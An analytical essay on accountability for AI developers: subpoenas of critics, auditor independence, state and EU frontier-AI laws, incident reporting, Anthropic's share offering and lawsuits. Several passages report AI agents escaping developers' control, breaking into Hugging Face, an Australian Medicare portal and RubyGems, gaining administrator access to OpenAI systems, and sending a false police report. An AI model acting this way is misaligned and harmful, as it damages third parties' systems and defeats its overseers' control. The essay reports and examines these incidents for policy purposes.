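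OpenAI put more open pressure on its critics in 2025. While fighting a lawsuit from Musk over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, it sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which then had three full-time staff. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a demand for documents, including private messages about California's SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted to know everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring.

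Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether Musk was coordinating them. Subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit, and asking who pays a critic is reasonable. But OpenAI did not need messages about a state safety bill to learn whether Musk was funding the groups, and the Midas Project had taken no part in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, a group of three cannot afford to answer such a demand from a large company, so other small groups had a reason to avoid criticising OpenAI. Revanur later graded OpenAI in the July 2026 Index, and a reader could fairly wonder whether the subpoena had made her harsher.

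### What accountants learned from Enron

Companies have paid their own auditors for more than a century. The arrangement failed at Enron, an American energy company that hid enormous debts and collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for checking its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other services. An Andersen partner who challenged the accounts therefore risked losing the consulting work as well as the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which let companies keep paying their auditors but under much tighter rules.

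| Rule for auditors of US public companies | Position in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| They cannot sell most kinds of consulting to a company they audit | Accenture evaluates Anthropic and builds products with it |
| Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client | A METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic around the time of the assessment |
| Independent directors hire the auditor | Labs choose which evaluators to admit |
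| A public board inspects the auditors' work | No public body inspects evaluators' work |

A lab could easily copy the first two rules now by writing them into its contracts. Inspection requires a law, and it creates new ties between inspectors and the firms they inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after it hired people from the American audit inspectorate and used leaked information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to check.

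Anthropic's preference for pooled money implies that changing who pays evaluators would make them more honest, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it can. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

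Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model would deceive its developers, and Gujarat had plenty of auditors. Random assignment does little when only a handful of organisations can do the work. The common fund and the second team would still be useful, but the second team would need to see the same evidence as the first, including what Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Companies that sell audits would also welcome such rules. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells independent assessments, warns in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in the White House accord, which relies on such assessments.

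## What follows from a bad verdict

A damning report by an honest auditor can change nothing unless someone who believes it can act against the company. Regulators can fine the company, judges can order it to stop, investors can withhold their money, and customers and recruits can go elsewhere. People tried most of these measures in 2026, with very uneven results.

### What the laws require

Of the three American state laws on frontier AI, only California's SB 53 is in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January. In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. The table draws mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier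 AI Models* (2026), and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main documents | Safety framework; a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Framework and model reports, mainly for the AI Office |
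| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

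All three state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and let these companies write the safety frameworks they must follow. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune.

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every eleven minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

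Illinois's yearly audits, which no other state requires, begin in 2028. Developers must give the auditor unredacted copies of the documents they publish under the act, and must publish the auditor's report with redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This might rule out a firm that does as much business with a developer as Accenture does with Anthropic, depending on how courts read "financial interest". But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, and a developer with a weak framework could still comply fully.

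### The first complaints and inquiries

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. Fortune (2026) reported that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

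A second set of allegations, from September, is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had tested the later models against its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. A court might accept the older framework's cybersecurity tests as a substitute for the newer one's, but it is hard to see how the older tests could replace a loss-of-control assessment they don't include.

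Both complaints are still allegations. The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53 because only the attorney general can enforce the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but the title page of his complaint cited California's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53.

European officials have stronger powers but have used them cautiously. According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to its formal powers if those fail. These allow it to demand information, test a model, require safeguards, impose fines or have a model withdrawn. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their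 house in order" and mentioned recalling models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had asked the two companies about their agents' break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, partly because the act mainly applies to models placed on the European market, and the models that broke into Hugging Face included experimental ones. Threatening a recall puts little pressure on a company if nobody outside it can use the model.

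The duty to report is also uncertain. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. But the act requires reports only of "serious" incidents and does not make clear how serious they have to be.

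### Three months without a warning

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the agent had done more damage, officials would have lost about three months in which to limit it.

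The 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws might not have helped even if the laws had been in force, because they define a "critical safety incident" largely by death, injury or catastrophic damage. An agent quietly entering a government database without hurting anyone would probably count only if it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

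The deadline also starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face. Developers send their reports to state officials, who have no general duty under these laws to warn the owner of the affected computers. New York's office will publish an annual report from January 2028, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents, so readers will not learn which company had which incident.

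Laws on stolen personal data offer a better model. Since 2003, California has required companies to notify residents when someone takes certain kinds of personal information. A similar rule for AI agents would require a developer to tell a system's owner when its agent had entered the system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt. The rule would not help with intrusions the developer failed to notice, but the developer could no longer choose whether to disclose the others.

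OpenAI has published much more since the summer, including the 19 cases on its incident page by mid-October. A month later, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* stated that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If both counts covered the same kind of event, the public would have seen fewer than a quarter of them. The counts may differ, though, since OpenAI could have grouped several losses of control into one published case or left out trivial ones. The state says it cannot tell either, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

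### Anthropic's share offering

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it took on new legal liability for its statements about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document contains an important false statement or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, though they usually would in a lawsuit over a misleading blog post.

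The prospect of such lawsuits probably made Anthropic more forthcoming. In its amended filing, the company announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. But securities law protects investors, who can recover money only if their shares lose value, so a company that took a reckless risk with the public and made a profit would owe its shareholders nothing.

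Investors could also learn from the filing who can stop a release. Before releasing a model, Anthropic assesses how useful it would be to cyberattackers and decides case by case whether to delay it, restrict access or withhold it. A board committee helps oversee safety, but under the RSP the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. This gives the Trust power over the people who supervise the chief executive, but electing directors is a slow way to stop a particular launch.

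Outside shareholders will find it hard to make the Trust do its job. To enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* mentions a possible valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, a tenth of the company would be worth $200 billion. Voting power and market value do not match exactly, but very few investors could afford a stake close to that size.

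Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, holders of $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue directors for neglecting that balance. They would rarely win, since the law protects directors who made an informed decision and had no personal stake in it. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

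Sharma advises boards to test whether their company can afford to be cautious. Before approving a launch, they should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills, the promises to customers and the effect on executives' pay. If a delay that long would cause a financial crisis, the power to order one is of little use.

Some investors wanted Anthropic to delay its share offering. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged the company to pause it until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the underwriter Morgan Stanley to postpone the offering, then wrote to prospective investors on 10 November urging caution. Anthropic went ahead, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised more than $81 billion.

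The letters were unlikely to stop the offering because so many other investors wanted shares. New York City's pension funds hold roughly $300 billion. If they had planned to put 1% of that into Anthropic and then withdrawn, the company would have had to raise $3 billion from other investors, less than 4% of what it raised. Investors who worry about safety may have more influence now that they can own shares, question directors and vote, though the founders' special shares and the Trust limit what those votes can achieve.

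### The November lawsuits

On 12 November, four non-profits filed suit in a San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, which develops Grok. They asked a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI alone in the same court.

The non-profits rely heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and similar warnings from the other companies. It also lists things AI agents have already done, such as sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its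 own unsafe products as inevitable.

The non-profits face two large obstacles. Private plaintiffs can use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes satisfy this by spending staff time on a problem that threatens its mission. That gives the non-profits an argument, but they still have to prove the expense. They are also asking one judge to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to halt. Even a judge who found that the companies had broken the law might prefer a narrower order.

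California's case is already narrower. The state accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It says hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. It also says agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

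*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The reply is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations. But it does not address whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate, which is central to the state's claim that the company misled people.

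Under the unfair competition law, the state does not have to show that it lost money, and it could win far more than SB 53 allows. The law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations when a company repeats a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI's statements about testing are a different sort of communication, so nobody can predict the size of any penalty from that case.

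Both cases are only weeks old, and neither has produced a ruling on the merits. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, but mainly over harm to people who used ChatGPT.

### Customers and recruits

Published grades seem able to change what businesses do, but better grades do not necessarily mean less harm, even when everyone can see them. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and concluded that the grades had not caused the fall in illness.

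AI customers also have less reason than diners to care about a bad grade. A diner who ignores one may get food poisoning, but a company that buys a model from a careless lab may never suffer from the lab's experiments. The agents that escaped from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, not the people paying for ChatGPT. Business customers might respond more to a low grade for privacy or reliability than to one for existential safety, because privacy and reliability problems affect them directly.

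After Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demands in February, customers sent Claude to the top of Apple's app chart. They were responding to a public quarrel about surveillance and weapons, so this is poor evidence that they would respond to a scorecard. Large buyers could have a more lasting effect through their contracts. Sharma suggests that they negotiate a right to be told when a developer materially changes its protections, and a way to end the contract if it does.

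An individual recruit has more power than a subscriber, because a lab can replace a lost subscriber more easily than a leading researcher. Amodei has described candidates telling rival companies why they chose Anthropic, which suggests that managers listen to them. But those candidates cared about particular practices, and a lab could adopt a popular one without improving its overall grade. Zarkesh and Coxon judged Anthropic harshly after working there, so they had much better information than any scorecard could provide.

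### What has changed conduct so far

Companies have responded fastest when someone with evidence exposed them. OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki posts a day after outside researchers exposed them, and it soon had a procedure for disclosing incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, it let in outside investigators and twice paused some of its training. It did this without being fined, but only because a victim or researcher could prove what had happened and the company cared about the embarrassment. xAI, which ended up with an F, instead stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey.

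Governments have had the most effect when a company needed something from them. In October 2025, OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring plan. California Attorney General Bonta said the state had won concessions to ensure that safety would be a priority (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Under the terms, a committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt a model's release. The federal government acted more directly in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two new models.

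The disclosure laws have mostly produced documents so far. SB 53 led OpenAI to publish a second safety framework, but the company then released several models without the risk tiers it had promised. Outsiders may miss some of the law's effect, because a lab that fixes a problem to avoid a fine leaves no case to count. The European rules probably encouraged xAI to publish a model card in 2025, which is a small improvement in openness but weak evidence of how carefully the company trains its models.

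In August, after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have done so to look responsible after a very public accident, or because the accident had changed its managers' minds. Legislators can write the stronger law without knowing which, then see whether OpenAI still supports it when it includes a duty to warn victims and a penalty larger than eleven minutes' revenue.
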